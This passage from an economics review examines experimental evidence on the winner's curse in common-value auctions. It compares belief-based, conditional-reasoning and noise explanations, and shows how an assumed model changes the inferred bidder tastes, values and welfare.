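Ivanov and colleagues concluded that these results cast serious doubt on belief-based explanations, but they left three explanations open. Students might follow a fixed rule of thumb, such as bidding what the object seems to be worth given their own signal. They might overlook the link between bids and signals as much in their own bids as in their rivals'. Or they might understand how rivals bid but fail to adjust their estimate for what winning would reveal. This last possibility would produce the same bids as cursedness in many auctions,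 but it is a failure of reasoning rather than a false belief.

### What do belief-based models predict here?

Costa-Gomes and Shimoji (2015) objected in *A Comment on "Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?"* that the conclusion rests on a misuse of theory. One of their points, as Camerer and colleagues describe it, is that part II is a one-person decision problem, with nobody else's behavior to guess. Level-k thinking is a theory of how people make such guesses.

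This is right about level-k thinking, but it only partly defends the belief-based account of the curse. Both belief models also assume that people respond as well as they can to their beliefs. That assumption alone implies that a student with accurate beliefs in part II should respond well to his own earlier bids. Most of the bids by persistent Overbidders were not good responses to their earlier bids.

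A second objection is that the way Ivanov and colleagues sorted the students can label someone an Overbidder even if he responds perfectly in part II. A random L1 bidder, for example, expects his rival to bid at random and so bids between 5 and 10 in part I. The lowest bid he can face in part II is therefore 5. With a signal of 3, he can bid 4.90 without any risk because he is certain to lose, but this counts as an overbid. With a signal of 7, he can safely bid 7.50 because none of his part I bids fell between 6.91 and 7.55. Camerer and colleagues' list of optimal bids for such a bidder includes clear overbids at seven signals (0 to 4, 6 and 7), and six are enough to make him an Overbidder.

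Costa-Gomes and Shimoji also reanalysed the data with a broader definition of Overbidders. According to Camerer and colleagues, this group clearly overbid at only 4 of the 11 signals in part II. That weakens the claim that overbidding persisted generally. But the problem with sorting students into groups does not explain the low share of best responses, because Ivanov and colleagues calculated that share directly from each student's earlier bids.

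Belief-based models also allow some bids that look irrational. In the *Supplement* to their comment (2015), Costa-Gomes and Shimoji work out the fully cursed equilibrium when bids must be in whole cents. A fully cursed bidder with a signal of 10 is certain that the object is worth 10 and expects no rival to bid more. Any bid above 9.10, even a million, is equally good for him. This indifference can account for one extravagant bid per student, but not for the repeated bids of the 15 Baseline and ShowBidFn students who bid above 10 at least six times in part I.

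The MinBid result is harder to explain by false beliefs. If students understood that nobody could bid below their signal, no belief consistent with that rule could make overbidding more profitable than bidding one's signal. But students who believed that rivals bid exactly their signals would expect overbidding to do no harm, so even here the theory does not strictly rule out overbidding.

### Why noisy bidders might change little

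Quantal response offers a different explanation for the lack of change. Suppose a student bid 2 above every signal in part I, up to a maximum of 10. In part II, he has a signal of 5 and faces a computer that bids as he did in part I. Bidding 5 earns him 6/11 of a unit on average and bidding 7 earns him 4/11, so bidding 7 again costs him 0.18 units, or about 9 cents. With a precision of 3.59, he would bid 5 only about twice as often as 7.

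A student who bid his signal in part I has even less reason to avoid overbidding in part II, because his rival now bids its signal too and every bid from his own signal upwards earns the same. If he chose among these bids at random, he would bid more than before. Camerer and colleagues therefore predict small changes overall, with some bids falling and others rising. They also see no reason why a cursed bidder who missed the link between bids and signals in part I would grasp it in part II.

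In their own experiment, Camerer and colleagues repeated the ShowBidFn procedure with 46 Caltech students. The average bid was 6.3 in part I and 6.2 in part II, while the median rose from 5.1 to 6.0. They estimated each student's precision from part I and used it, with the student's earlier bids, to forecast part II. For 36 of the 46 students, these forecasts fitted far better than a model of nearly perfect best response. Such forecasts also fitted better for 93 of 108 students in the data from Ivanov and colleagues.

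This comparison shows that few students responded almost perfectly, but it is weak evidence that the quantal response forecasts are good. A model that assumes nearly perfect responses scores very poorly whenever someone makes a clear mistake. Camerer and colleagues report that completely random bidding would give each Caltech student's part II bids a log-likelihood of −39. The best-response model scored between −60 and −513 for these 36 students, so random bidding would also have scored higher for every one of them. The quantal response forecasts scored between −28 and −63, so some were worse than random bidding.

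The reply weakens the original test. If people respond only loosely to small differences in payoff, correcting their beliefs may hardly change their bids. But the reply does not explain why their responses are so loose. A student who overlooks what winning reveals would also look imprecise to an analyst who assumes the student calculates expected payoffs correctly.

### Overpaying when there is no rival

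*The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (Charness and Levin, 2007) removed the other players altogether. It adapted the problem of buying a company from an owner who knows its value. Each participant, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, saw 100 cards on a screen, with values from 0 to 99. The computer shuffled the cards and turned them face down, and the participant named a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least as high as the card's value, the participant paid the bid and received one and a half times the value. Otherwise the participant paid nothing and received nothing.

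The best bid is 0. Someone who bids 60 buys only cards worth 60 or less, which are worth 30 on average. He receives 45 on average, so he loses 15. The average card in the whole deck would pay him about 74, so the bid looks attractive to anyone who forgets that it never buys cards worth more than 60.

Neither cursed equilibrium nor level-k thinking strictly applies, since there is no seller, but Charness and Levin worked out what a fully cursed buyer would do if he treated the computer as one. They also tried a version with higher card values, so that the best bid would not be at the bottom of the range, and two versions in which each card had one of only two values. The table gives the range across groups, which differed in the order of the tasks and the detail of the instructions.

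| Card values | Best bid | Fully cursed bid | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99 | 0 | 37.5 | Average bid 29 to 39; 8% to 40% of bids were 0 |
| 20 to 119 | 40 | 62.5 | Average bid 63 to 68; 83% to 88% of bids were above 40 |
| 0 or 99 | 0 | 0 | 30% to 59% of bids were 0 |
| 20 or 119 | 20 | 20 | 49% to 58% of bids were 20 |

In the first two versions, the average bid is close to what a fully cursed buyer would offer, but the two-value versions rule out full cursedness as the explanation. With values of 0 and 99, a fully cursed buyer thinks a purchase brings him 74.25 on average, whatever he bids. He would therefore never bid 99, and would instead bid 0 for a half chance of buying for nothing. A level-k buyer who expects the computer to accept bids at random would also bid 0. Yet more than 40% of actual bids were 99 or 100.

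Noise alone does not explain these bids well either. A bid of 99 buys any card and either gains 49.5 or loses 99, for an average loss of 24.75. A bid of 40 buys only the worthless cards and loses 20 on average. Every bid from 1 to 49 loses less on average than 99, so in a regular quantal response model people should choose each of them more often than 99. Instead, people almost always bid 0 or 99. They saw that only those two bids made sense, but they often chose 99, the worse one.

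A taste for gambling could produce this pattern, so Charness and Levin offered 46 other people the same choice as a set of lotteries with stated gains, losses and probabilities. The lottery equivalent to bidding 0 was chosen by 39 people, and the one equivalent to bidding 99 by only 4. With values of 20 and 119, 30 of 40 people chose the lottery equivalent to the best bid. Most people apparently dislike the gamble when its outcomes and probabilities are stated.

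The lottery comparison is imperfect. People chose a lottery once but made 30 bids in each version of the card task, where boredom could matter more. After a bid that bought nothing, they were more than twice as likely to raise their bid as to lower it, perhaps because they wanted something to happen. Moser (2019), in *Hypothetical Thinking and the Winner's Curse*, adds that turning the task into lotteries changes its whole structure, so easier reasoning may not be the only reason for the improvement.

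Ivanov and colleagues raised a different concern: buying a company is not a common-value auction, and people may think differently against human opponents. Charness and Levin's results therefore show that a similar error can arise without any belief about other people, but they do not measure how much of the error in auctions has the same source.

### Separating conditional reasoning from beliefs

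Koch and Penczynski (2018), in *The Winner's Curse: Conditional Reasoning and Belief Formation*, measured both in one experiment. In their first-price auction, two bidders compete for an object of value W. One gets a signal of W + 3 and the other W − 3, but neither knows which one they have. Each bid must be within 8 of the bidder's signal.

If both bidders subtract the same amount from their signals, the one with the higher signal always wins, and the object is worth 3 less than that signal. A bidder with a signal of 125 should therefore expect the object to be worth 122 if he wins, although his signal alone suggests 125. In equilibrium, both bid 8 below their signals, which is the lowest bid allowed.

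Koch and Penczynski then built a second game that requires no such inference. Both players know that the object is worth either 122 or 128, and neither has a private signal. If the two bids are less than 6 apart, each player has an even chance of winning, and the winner gets the lower value. A player who bids at least 6 more than his rival is sure to win and is equally likely to get either value. The best response to any given rival is the same as in the auction, but the bidder can now read in the rules what he would otherwise have to infer.

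Subjects played each game against people and against a computer. They knew that the computer always bid its signal in the first game and the average of the two possible values in the second. The best bid against the computer is 5.99 below a reference point, which is the subject's own signal in the first game and the average value in the second. Koch and Penczynski's 2015 working paper gives detailed results for 96 of the subjects, who played one of the two games first, starting with human rivals. The table shows how far the average bid was from the reference point. In its last column, a reasonable bid is 5 to 8 below the reference point against people and 5 to 5.99 below it against the computer.

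| | Average bid | Winners who lost money | Subjects making reasonable bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, human rival | −1.80 | 61% | 12% |
| Auction, known computer rival | −3.37 | 45% | 54% |
| Inference removed, human rival | −4.00 | 32% | 39% |
| Inference removed, known computer rival | −5.00 | 13% | 80% |

Knowing the rival's strategy helped a good deal here, unlike in Ivanov and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that "the rival bids its signal" is much easier to use than a list of one's own 11 bids, some of them erratic. The subjects in the table played against people before they played against the computer, so practice might also have helped. But in the auction, people who faced the computer first also bid about one unit lower than people who faced a human first.

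The 2018 version scores play on a scale from 0 (equilibrium) to 1 (random). With a known rival and no inference to make, subjects scored 0.29. Having to make the inference added 0.18, and having to form beliefs about a human rival added 0.20. Facing both difficulties, as in an ordinary auction, added 0.52, more than the two separate effects combined.

Koch and Penczynski think that many subjects never formed a belief about their rival, which is a different problem from the one in cursed equilibrium or level-k thinking. In the auction, 27 of 50 subjects bid reasonably against the computer. But against people, 17 of these 27 had bid less than 3 below their signal, which is never better than some lower bid, whatever the rival does. These 17 could respond to a strategy once they knew it, but they had not been responding well to any belief when they bid against people.

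The second game may overstate the role of inference, since it also removes private signals and its unusual rules may draw attention to the lower value. In their working paper, Koch and Penczynski reply that the difference between the games also appears against the computer, where what the rival knows doesn't matter. This difference was weaker among subjects who faced the computer first. Koch and Penczynski also cite an experiment by Levin and Reiss in which the curse occurred even though the payment rule incorporated the bad news from winning.

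### Telling bidders that they have won

A smaller change is to keep the same auction but tell bidders whether they won before their bids are final. Moser did this in a second-price auction for an object worth the sum of two signals. After a first round of bids, some subjects learned whether each bid had won, but not what they had earned, and could change that bid while their opponent's stayed the same.

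A cursed bidder who learns that he has won has no reason to lower his bid. In a second-price auction, he has already bid as much as he thinks the object would be worth if he won, and the news doesn't change that estimate. But a bidder who had never considered what winning would reveal might well want to lower his bid.

In this auction, naive bidders bid too much with low signals and too little with high ones, so lowering a winning bid makes sense mainly when the signal is low. Subjects lowered 78.7% of their winning bids with low signals and 42.3% with high signals. They were more likely to avoid the curse when learning that they had won gave them enough information about the opponent's signal.

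But many of the changes were poorly reasoned. Most subjects who learned they had lost raised their bids whether their signal was high or low, although raising a bid with a low signal often leads to overpaying. Moser suspects disappointment at losing explains part of this. An analyst who saw only the revised bids could mistake that reaction for a sign that the object was worth more.

Two more experiments support the idea that people reason better about events they have seen than about events they must imagine. Moser describes one by Esponda and Vespa in which a subject and two computers voted on whether a ball was red or blue. The computers followed a known rule, under which the subject's vote could change the result only if the ball was blue, so voting blue was always best. Subjects made significantly fewer mistakes when they knew that their vote would decide the result than when they had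 to imagine it.

Levin, Peck and Ivanov compared two versions of a Dutch auction. In the first, the auction ended as soon as a bidder stopped the price clock, so that bidder knew he had won. In the second, the clock kept running silently until every bidder had stopped it, so nobody knew when choosing a price whether they had won. Subjects did better in the first version.

### Beliefs, reasoning or noise?

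Failure of conditional reasoning has the best support as a cause of the curse, because it can produce the error even when there is no rival to have beliefs about. It is not the only cause, since Koch and Penczynski's subjects found it roughly as hard to form a belief about a human rival as to reason conditionally, and each difficulty made the other worse. Random error also matters, and it is the main reason the lack of change in Ivanov and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence against belief-based models than it first seemed.

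The formula for cursed bidding is still useful, because a person who understands his rivals perfectly but ignores what winning would reveal bids r(x) in a second-price auction, exactly as a fully cursed bidder does. Charness and Levin report that Eyster and Rabin favour a looser reading of their theory, in which players do not think through the logic of the other side's strategy. Partial cursedness is less well supported on this reading because, as Ivanov and colleagues point out, nobody has shown that the formula describes people who adjust for winning but not by enough.

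The explanations differ in what they predict when the auction changes. If bidders misjudge how rivals bid, publishing records of past bids and signals should lower bids. If they fail to consider what they could infer from winning, such records may have little effect, and a format that lets them react after learning that they have won should lower bids more. In either case, bids would change even though the object was still worth the same to the bidders.

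## What values does each model infer from identical bids?

Analysts who agree on every bid can still disagree about how much the bidders enjoy winning, and even about whether the winners gained or lost. In a constructed example, six people bid in the Kagel-Levin second-price auction with a = 24, and each always bids exactly his signal. No real group bids this consistently, but the simplification makes the disagreements easy to calculate. The analyst knows the signals and has to infer only what the bidders want.

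### A bidding formula with a taste for winning

The winner receives the object's value minus the price, plus a fixed amount c that represents a taste for winning. Losers receive nothing. We assume for now that all six bidders have the same c and know that they do.

Everyone then bids c more than he otherwise would. To see why, write each bid as c + d. The winner gains c from winning, but the price he pays also contains c, so the two cancel. He is left with the object's value minus the second-highest d. Choosing d is therefore the same problem as choosing a bid when nobody has a taste for winning. This holds for cursed bidders too, because they misjudge what rivals' bids reveal, not how much they enjoy winning. Adding c to the cursed bid gives

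b(x) = x + c − (1 − χ)A, where A = a(N − 2)/(2N).

The full value adjustment A is 24 × 4/12 = 8 in the example. Since everyone bids x, the formula gives a taste of c = 8(1 − χ). An analyst who assumes equilibrium (χ = 0) infers a taste of 8, one who assumes half-cursed bidders (χ = 1/2) infers 4, and one who assumes fully cursed bidders (χ = 1) infers 0.

In the level-k model, a random L1 bidder thinks rivals' bids carry no information, so he bids x + c, where c is his taste for winning. A bid of x therefore implies a taste of 0. A random L2 bidder with no taste for winning would bid x − 9.6. If an L2 bidder thinks his L1 rivals share his taste, c raises everyone's bid equally, so a bid of x implies a taste of 9.6.

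But he might think that his rivals have no such taste. He would then take a rival bid of 100 to mean a signal of 100, not 90.4. If his own signal were 100 and he barely won at that price, he would expect the object to be worth 92, so a taste of 8 would be enough to explain his bid. Level-k theory does not specify what people believe about other people's tastes, so the analyst has to choose. The truthful L2 would bid about 8.5 above his signal if he had no taste for winning, so bidding only his signal implies that he dislikes winning by about 8.5.

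### Do the winners gain or lose?

To find out what the winners pay, picture the six signals spread over a range of 24 centred on the true value s. On average they divide the range into seven equal gaps, so the second-highest signal is five-sevenths of the way up, at

s − 12 + 24 × 5/7 = s + 5.14.

That signal is also the price, so winners lose 5.14 in money on average, and their net payoff is c − 5.14. The table assumes that L2 thinks his rivals share his taste. The last column gives one bidder's best bid, given his inferred taste, if his five rivals kept bidding their signals.

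| Assumed model | Inferred taste (c) | Winner's average net payoff | Best bid for one bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 8 | +2.86 | x |
| Half-cursed (χ = 0.5) | 4 | −1.14 | x − 4.8 |
| Fully cursed (χ = 1) | 0 | −5.14 | x − 9.6 |
| Random L1 | 0 | −5.14 | x − 9.6 |
| Random L2 | 9.6 | +4.46 | about x + 18 |

The best bids follow from the formula for v(x,y) that Crawford and Iriberri derive, where y is the highest rival signal and here also the price. When y is below x, winning is worth

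v(x,y) + c − y = c − 8 + (5/6)(x − y).

This is positive when the price is more than 1.2 × (8 − c) below the bidder's signal. With c = 0, he should therefore stop at x − 9.6. With c = 9.6, he still gains 1.6 when the price equals his signal. He also gains at prices well above his signal, because a higher rival signal also means that the object is probably worth more.

The models thus lead to opposite advice. Suppose an adviser persuades one bidder to bid 9.6 less. If the bidder is fully cursed, his average payoff per auction, including auctions he loses, rises from −0.86 to just above zero. If he has a taste of 8 and understands the auction, his average payoff falls from 0.48 to 0.08. If he is an L2, the adviser should have told him to bid more.

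The effect of public information also depends on the model. If the seller announces the object's true value before the bidding, everyone bids that value plus c, and the winner's net payoff is zero under every model. The announcement therefore lowers the seller's revenue by 5.14 if the winner is fully cursed and raises it by 2.86 if the winner is playing the equilibrium, with the winner's payoff changing by the same amount in the opposite direction. Eyster and Rabin argue more generally that a seller whose bidders suffer the winner's curse would rather not commit to revealing what he knows, whereas under standard auction theory he would prefer to commit. A seller could choose either policy, depending on which model he uses to explain the same past bids.

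In this design, the analyst's choice of χ determines whether he infers that winners gain or lose. The inferred net payoff is 2.86 − 8χ however high the bids are, so better data on bids cannot settle the question. Suppose everyone bids 20 above his signal. An analyst who assumes equilibrium (χ = 0) raises the inferred taste from 8 to 28, but the price also rises by 20, so he still concludes that winners gain 2.86.

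### Protecting bidders, or letting them enjoy themselves

Some researchers assume that the losses are real. Chen, Eden and Wang (2021), in *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents*, design auctions in which a cursed winner never pays more than the object is worth to him. In their example, two people each know how much is in their own wallet, from $0 to $100, and bid for the contents of both. A fully cursed bidder expects the other wallet to hold $50, even when he wins.

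The seller could compensate winners who overpay. If he must not lose money himself, Chen and colleagues find that he does best in this example by selling only when the loser's wallet holds at least $50, because the winner has then not overestimated its contents. When the object is worth the highest of the bidders' signals, as in the maximum-value auction, such a seller can never sell to cursed bidders. Restricting sales in this way is a sensible safeguard if bidders are making a mistake, but if they bid high because they enjoy winning, it denies them something they were willing to pay for.

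*Pyrrhic victories* (van den Bos, Golka and colleagues, 2013) treats overbidding as the money people will give up to win. After a tutorial on the rules, 40 men each took part in 70 five-bidder first-price auctions. Their four rivals were really a computer. The statistical model adds to monetary profit a payoff for winning and a penalty for losing, and assumes that people learn from their results which bids give the highest payoff. Van den Bos and colleagues note that without those two terms, the model would always end up at the equilibrium bid. By construction, then, any overbidding that persists after practice counts as a taste for winning or a dislike of losing. Yet fully cursed bidders with no taste for winning would also overbid in a five-bidder auction of this kind, bidding 60% of the way from the equilibrium bid to their signal.

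Cursedness does not easily explain one result. Stanford participants bid more when the screen showed each player's university and some rivals appeared to come from Berkeley. The logos gave no information about the object's value, so some of the extra bidding was probably social. But this result concerns only the difference between the two groups, and it does not show that the overbidding they had in common was also a taste.

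The +2.86 also assumes that c is a pleasure of winning rather than a pain of losing. Bids can't distinguish the two, because they depend only on how much better winning is than losing. A bidder who gains 8 from winning bids the same as one who suffers 8 from losing. But if c is a pain of losing, the winner in the constructed example loses 5.14, the five losers suffer 8 each, and all six would have been better off without the auction. An analyst who knows that c is 8 and that nobody is cursed therefore still needs to know which kind of taste c represents before he can call the auction a success.

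### Why one auction setting cannot separate c from χ

The constructed example is one case of a general problem. Suppose that everyone in a Kagel-Levin second-price auction bids his signal plus some constant k. Choose any χ from 0 to 1 and set

c = k + (1 − χ)A.

Substituting this into the bidding formula gives b(x) = x + k at every signal. Every value of χ therefore fits the bids perfectly when paired with the right c. A is constant as long as the number of bidders and the spread of signals stay the same, so data from more auctions can only make the estimate of k more precise. The analyst still cannot tell how much of k + A comes from the taste c and how much from χA, the part of the value adjustment that bidders fail to make.

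A perfect fit is therefore not evidence for either equilibrium with a taste of 8 or full cursedness with no taste. New bids from the same auction can't distinguish the two models either, because both make the same predictions. Adding random errors to the bids doesn't change this if the error distribution doesn't depend on c or χ, because every pair on the line then has the same likelihood. An analyst who measures k = 0 from these bids can report χ = 1 only by assuming c = 0.

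The algebra comes from Eyster and Rabin's proof that a cursed player acts exactly like an uncursed player with different payoffs. In the Kagel-Levin design, the naive estimate exceeds the adjusted one by 8 at every signal, so a fixed taste for winning can have exactly the same effect on bids as this change in payoffs.

In other designs it cannot. In Avery and Kagel's auctions, where the object is worth the sum of two signals, adding a fixed taste to the cursed bid gives

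b(x) = (2 − χ)x + 2.5χ + c.

Cursedness changes the slope of bids against signals, but a constant taste for winning does not. Eyster and Rabin fitted a straight line to the inexperienced subjects' bids and found a slope of 1.00 and an intercept of 2.95. Taken at face value, those numbers imply χ = 1 and c = 0.45. To explain the same line without cursedness, the taste would have to be 2.95 − x for a bidder with signal x. Bidders would enjoy winning by 1.95 when their signal was 1, and dislike it by 1.05 when their signal was 4. That is implausible, but only an assumption about tastes rules it out. If the taste can vary freely with the signal, bids from a single setting cannot distinguish it from cursedness.

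Even in the Kagel-Levin design, an analyst could also separate the two explanations if people make errors less often when they cost more. Take a bidder in the constructed example who has a taste for winning of 8 and correct beliefs. Bidding 4 less than his signal costs him 0.16 per auction on average, but bidding 4 more costs him only 0.00006. When the highest rival signal is slightly above his own, his own signal adds almost nothing to what the rival's reveals. The object is then worth almost exactly 8 less than the price, and his taste for winning offsets that loss. A fully cursed bidder with no taste for winning thinks the same overbid would cost him 0.33. The first bidder would therefore often bid far above his signal, and the second seldom would. But this test replaces one assumption about behaviour with another, because it works only if the analyst has the right theory of errors.

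### When only one bidder has the taste

The formula with c also requires all bidders to have the same taste for winning. If one bidder likes winning slightly more than the rest, his bid may rise by much more than the difference. Suppose five bidders have a taste of 8, understand the auction and bid their signals, while the sixth has a taste of 9. For the reason just given, he gains about 1 each time he wins at a price slightly above his signal, and his best bid is about 16 above his signal. An analyst applying the formula to that bid would infer a taste of 24.

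A fully cursed bidder reacts far less. He thinks he learns nothing from winning, so an extra 1 of taste raises his bid by 1. Avery and Kagel tested something close to this by making the object worth an extra 1 to one of their two bidders. In equilibrium, the rival becomes so cautious that the bidder with the advantage always wins. Cohen and Li calculate that he would win about 78% of the time under cursed bidding, and he actually won 62% to 71%. Inferring these bidders' tastes one for one from their bids may therefore be a reasonable approximation, but equilibrium theory would not justify it.

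### Misreading the object instead of the bidder

Outside the laboratory the analyst usually doesn't see signals, and the same mistake takes another form. Suppose he assumes that nobody has a taste for winning and works back from each bid to the signal behind it. The formula then becomes

x = b + 8(1 − χ).

An analyst who sees a bid of 100 infers a signal of 108 if he assumes equilibrium, 104 with half-cursed bidders, 100 with fully cursed bidders and 109.6 with a random L2 bidder. Signals average out to the true value, so if the bids for an oil tract average 100, an analyst who assumes equilibrium thinks the tract is worth about 108, while one who assumes fully cursed bidders thinks it is worth 100.

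The disagreement about welfare is the same as before. The first analyst again concludes that winners gain 2.86 on average, this time because he overestimates the value of what they bought by 8. But the practical consequences differ. An analyst who mistakes the winner's curse for a taste for winning still values the oil correctly, though he misjudges the company's motives. One who mistakes unadjusted bids for high signals overvalues the oil, and a government that relies on him may set its minimum price too high. Drilling can expose this second error, but accounts can't expose the first because they don't record the pleasure of winning.

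The second error is easy to make in practice because, according to Eyster and Rabin, most research that estimates bidders' valuations explicitly assumes that they avoid the winner's curse. The distinction matters less in a private-value auction. If someone bids 58 for an object with a resale value of 50, an analyst can attribute the extra 8 to a taste for winning or count it as part of the object's value to him, and nobody can infer the object's value to others from the bid.

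A third possibility arises when people can see one another's bids. *Competition strength influences individual preferences in an auction game* points out that someone unsure how much he likes a painting may take rival bids as a sign of its quality and come to want it more. His apparent taste for winning would then be a real change in how much he values the painting. Unlike a bidder who only enjoyed winning, he would value it just as much if he later received it as a gift.

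### What noise does to the inference

Quantal response equilibrium has no similar one-line formula, because it predicts the probability of each bid rather than a single bid. In principle, it cannot produce the constructed example, in which everyone always bids his signal. With correct beliefs and a taste of 8, precision would have to be nearly 38,000 for an overbid of 4 to be a tenth as common as a bid equal to the signal. At 3.59, the precision estimated from the maximum-value experiment, the two bids would be almost equally common.

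To see how noise changes the inferred taste, let five bidders go on bidding their signals, and suppose that the sixth bids his signal a third of the time and 8 below it two-thirds of the time. If he bids his signal, he wins one auction in six and averages −0.857 in money. If he bids 8 less, he wins 1.5% of the time and averages 0.008. A taste for winning adds c times the chance of winning to each payoff. According to the logit rule, he chooses the higher bid

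exp(λ(0.152c − 0.866))

times as often as the lower one. Since he chooses it half as often, his taste must be

c = 5.69 − 4.56/λ.

An analyst who thinks the bidder is very precise infers a taste of nearly 5.7. If he assumes λ = 2, he infers 3.4, and if he assumes λ = 0.8, he infers almost exactly 0. In the last case he attributes the high bids to error. The frequency of a third bid would help him estimate λ, but only if the errors are logit. Since λ multiplies payoffs, he can measure a taste in money only if he knows the monetary stakes.

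An analyst who leaves out noise can also infer a taste for winning that a bidder doesn't have. In the earlier example from the maximum-value auction, a bidder with λ = 3.59 and no taste for winning faced a rival who always bid his own signal. In an equilibrium without errors, everyone would bid his signal plus c, the taste for winning. An analyst who assumed that equilibrium would infer from the noisy bidder's average bids a taste of 5 at a signal of 0, 1.6 at a signal of 5 and −1.1 at a signal of 10. This variation should make him suspicious, but if he pooled all the signals he would see only that the bidder tends to overbid.

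Where payoffs are flat, even a perfectly rational bidder's choice is weak evidence of what he wants. Against the same rival, a bid of 11 wins every time at a price never above the object's value, so it is a best response whether the bidder gets nothing extra from winning or would pay a very large sum to win.

Analysts can still estimate tastes or values under quantal response by finding the estimates that make the observed bids most likely. Bajari and Hortacsu, in *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, use it as one of four models to recover valuations from the same experimental bids. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions*, estimated a model with noise and a joy of winning. It fitted reasonably well, but significantly worse than a model with noise and risk aversion.

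These estimates depend on keeping the unknown payoffs simple, for example by using a single c for every bid. Haile and colleagues cite a result by Steven Berry that if the distribution of the random terms is fixed, an analyst who can choose a separate payoff for each option can reproduce any choice frequencies exactly. That analyst could assume any λ and still fit every bid.

Even after the analyst has chosen c and λ, quantal response also doesn't determine a bidder's welfare, because the random terms may be errors or real payoffs that the analyst left out. If the sixth bidder has λ = 0.8 and no fixed taste for winning, and his random terms are errors, his average payoff is just the money he earns, −0.28 per auction. If the terms are real payoffs that average zero for each bid, he tends to choose a bid when its random payoff is high, and his average payoff is +0.52.

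## How close do inferred values and tastes come to the truth when the experimenter knows it?

In first-price auctions, an analyst who assumes risk-neutral equilibrium overestimates bidders' values by roughly a fifth when there are three bidders, but the error is small when there are six. Allowing for risk aversion removes most of the error, but allowing for the random errors of quantal response does not. A model with both noise and risk aversion fits bids best when the analyst already knows the values, but it fits badly when he has to infer them, and another model recovers the values more accurately.

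The evidence comes from private-value auctions, where there is no winner's curse to correct for. The experimenter assigns each subject a value and pays him that amount minus his bid if he wins. An analyst can infer the values from the bids alone and compare them with the assigned ones. But the experimenter controls only the money, so if a subject also enjoys winning, an estimate above his assigned value may correctly measure what winning was worth to him.

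### Noise, risk aversion and the joy of winning

Goeree and colleagues designed their 2002 experiment to test whether people overbid because overbidding costs little. Two bidders competed in a first-price auction with whole-number bids, and each bidder's value was equally likely to be any of six numbers. The experiment used two sets of values, with the same equilibrium bids but different costs of error. For the four middle values in each set, the table gives the cost of missing the equilibrium bid by 1 when the rival plays the equilibrium strategy.

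| | Low set | High set |
|---|---|---|
| Possible values | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 11 | 0, 3, 5, 7, 9, 12 |
| Equilibrium bids | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Average cost of bidding 1 too much | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Average cost of bidding 1 too little | 0.08 | 0.25 |

A bidder in the low set with a value of 6 earns 1.75 on average from the equilibrium bid of 3, 1.67 from a bid of 2 and 1.50 from a bid of 4, so bidding 1 too low loses less than bidding 1 too high. If random errors alone explained the bids, subjects with the low set would mostly have bid too little. Subjects overbid with both sets, though more often with the high one. The size of the loss from an error therefore matters, but something else also raises bids.

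Goeree and colleagues explained the bids with two parameters, noise and risk aversion. A bidder with risk aversion r values a profit of y at y^(1−r), so a bidder with r = 0 is risk neutral and one with r = 0.5 values a profit at its square root. In the example, a bid of 3 wins 58% of the time for a profit of 3, and a bid of 4 wins 75% of the time for a profit of 2. The lower bid earns more money on average, but the higher bid is slightly better for a bidder with r = 0.5 (1.06 against 1.01). Bajari and Hortacsu report an r of around 0.5 for this experiment. Both estimates were highly significant and similar for the two sets of values, and the model closely fit the whole distribution of bids.

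A distorted sense of probability explains the bids equally well. A loser gets nothing, so ranking bids by the chance of winning times the square root of the profit gives the same order as ranking them by the square of the chance times the profit. A bidder with r = 0.5 therefore makes the same choice as a risk-neutral bidder who squares the chance of winning, treating 75% as 56%. According to Turocy and Cason, the best-fitting weighting function had this form rather than the inverted-S shape that other researchers have proposed, in which people overweight small chances and underweight large ones.

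A joy of winning fits worse, probably because a fixed taste shared by all bidders raises every bid by the same amount in first-price auctions too. Actual overbidding tends to grow with the value. In a three-bidder experiment that Bajari and Hortacsu analysed, subjects bid about $0.50 above equilibrium when their value was $3 and about $4 above it when their value was $27. If a fixed joy of winning explained the $4, someone with a value of $3 would bid about $6, but no subject bid more than the object was worth to them.

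Crawford and Iriberri refitted the bids from the 2002 experiment with level-k thinking and QRE. When each subject has his own precision, level-k fits clearly better, with a log-likelihood of −569.53 against −624.28 for QRE. But their QRE leaves out risk aversion and joy of winning, so it is not the model that Goeree and colleagues favoured. The comparison shows that level-k describes the bids better than noise alone.

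It is also unclear how much of that better fit comes from level-k beliefs. Rasooly (2022), in *Going... going... wrong*, points out that level-k and equilibrium predict almost the same bids in this experiment. Against a random L0 who bids anywhere from 0 to 11, for instance, an L1 in the low set bids exactly as in equilibrium at every value. But he expects errors to cost different amounts. With a value of 11, this L1 thinks that bidding 3 too much costs less than bidding 3 too little (0.63 against 0.88). For a bidder who correctly expects an equilibrium rival, the overbid costs more than the underbid (2.50 against 1.75). Level-k may therefore fit better partly because its false beliefs make large overbids seem less costly than they are.

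### Recovering the assigned values

Inferring bidders' values from their bids is harder than fitting bids to known values. Bajari and Hortacsu tried it with bids from an experiment by Dyer, Kagel and Levin, in which 18 MBA students at the University of Houston received values drawn uniformly from $0 to $30. For each auction, the students named one bid for facing two rivals and another for facing five, and a random draw determined which applied. Bajari and Hortacsu compared four models by using each to infer the distribution of values from the bids alone, then measuring its distance from the true distribution.

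Under risk-neutral equilibrium, the analyst infers value = b + G/g, where b is the bid, G is its chance of winning and g is the rate at which that chance rises with the bid. A rough calculation suggests that this gives values that are too high with three bidders. Students with a value of $20 bid about $16.30 on average against two rivals and $17.40 against five. If bids are spread evenly upwards from zero, G/g is half the bid with two rivals and a fifth of it with five, so the analyst infers values of about $24.50 and $20.90. *Identifying the Source of Misbehavior in First-Price Auctions with Bounds on Overbidding* (Rezende, 2006) reports that the highest three-bidder bid was $26. The same calculation gives that bidder a value of $39, though no value exceeded $30.

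Bajari and Hortacsu also tried a version in which risk-neutral bidders account for differences in how their rivals bid. They estimated a separate bid distribution for each student and combined those of his rivals to calculate his chance of winning. Formally, this version assumes that the students drew their values from different distributions, which is false. Bajari and Hortacsu discovered "quite by accident" that it gave better estimates, and they had no deep explanation for the differences between students. Some students may have found winning more thrilling or been less attentive.

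With risk aversion, the formula changes to

value = b + (1 − r)G/g.

A risk-averse bidder gives up some profit for a better chance of winning, so the same bid implies a lower value. With r = 0.5, the student who bids $16.30 against two rivals appears to have a value of about $20.40, close to the true $20.

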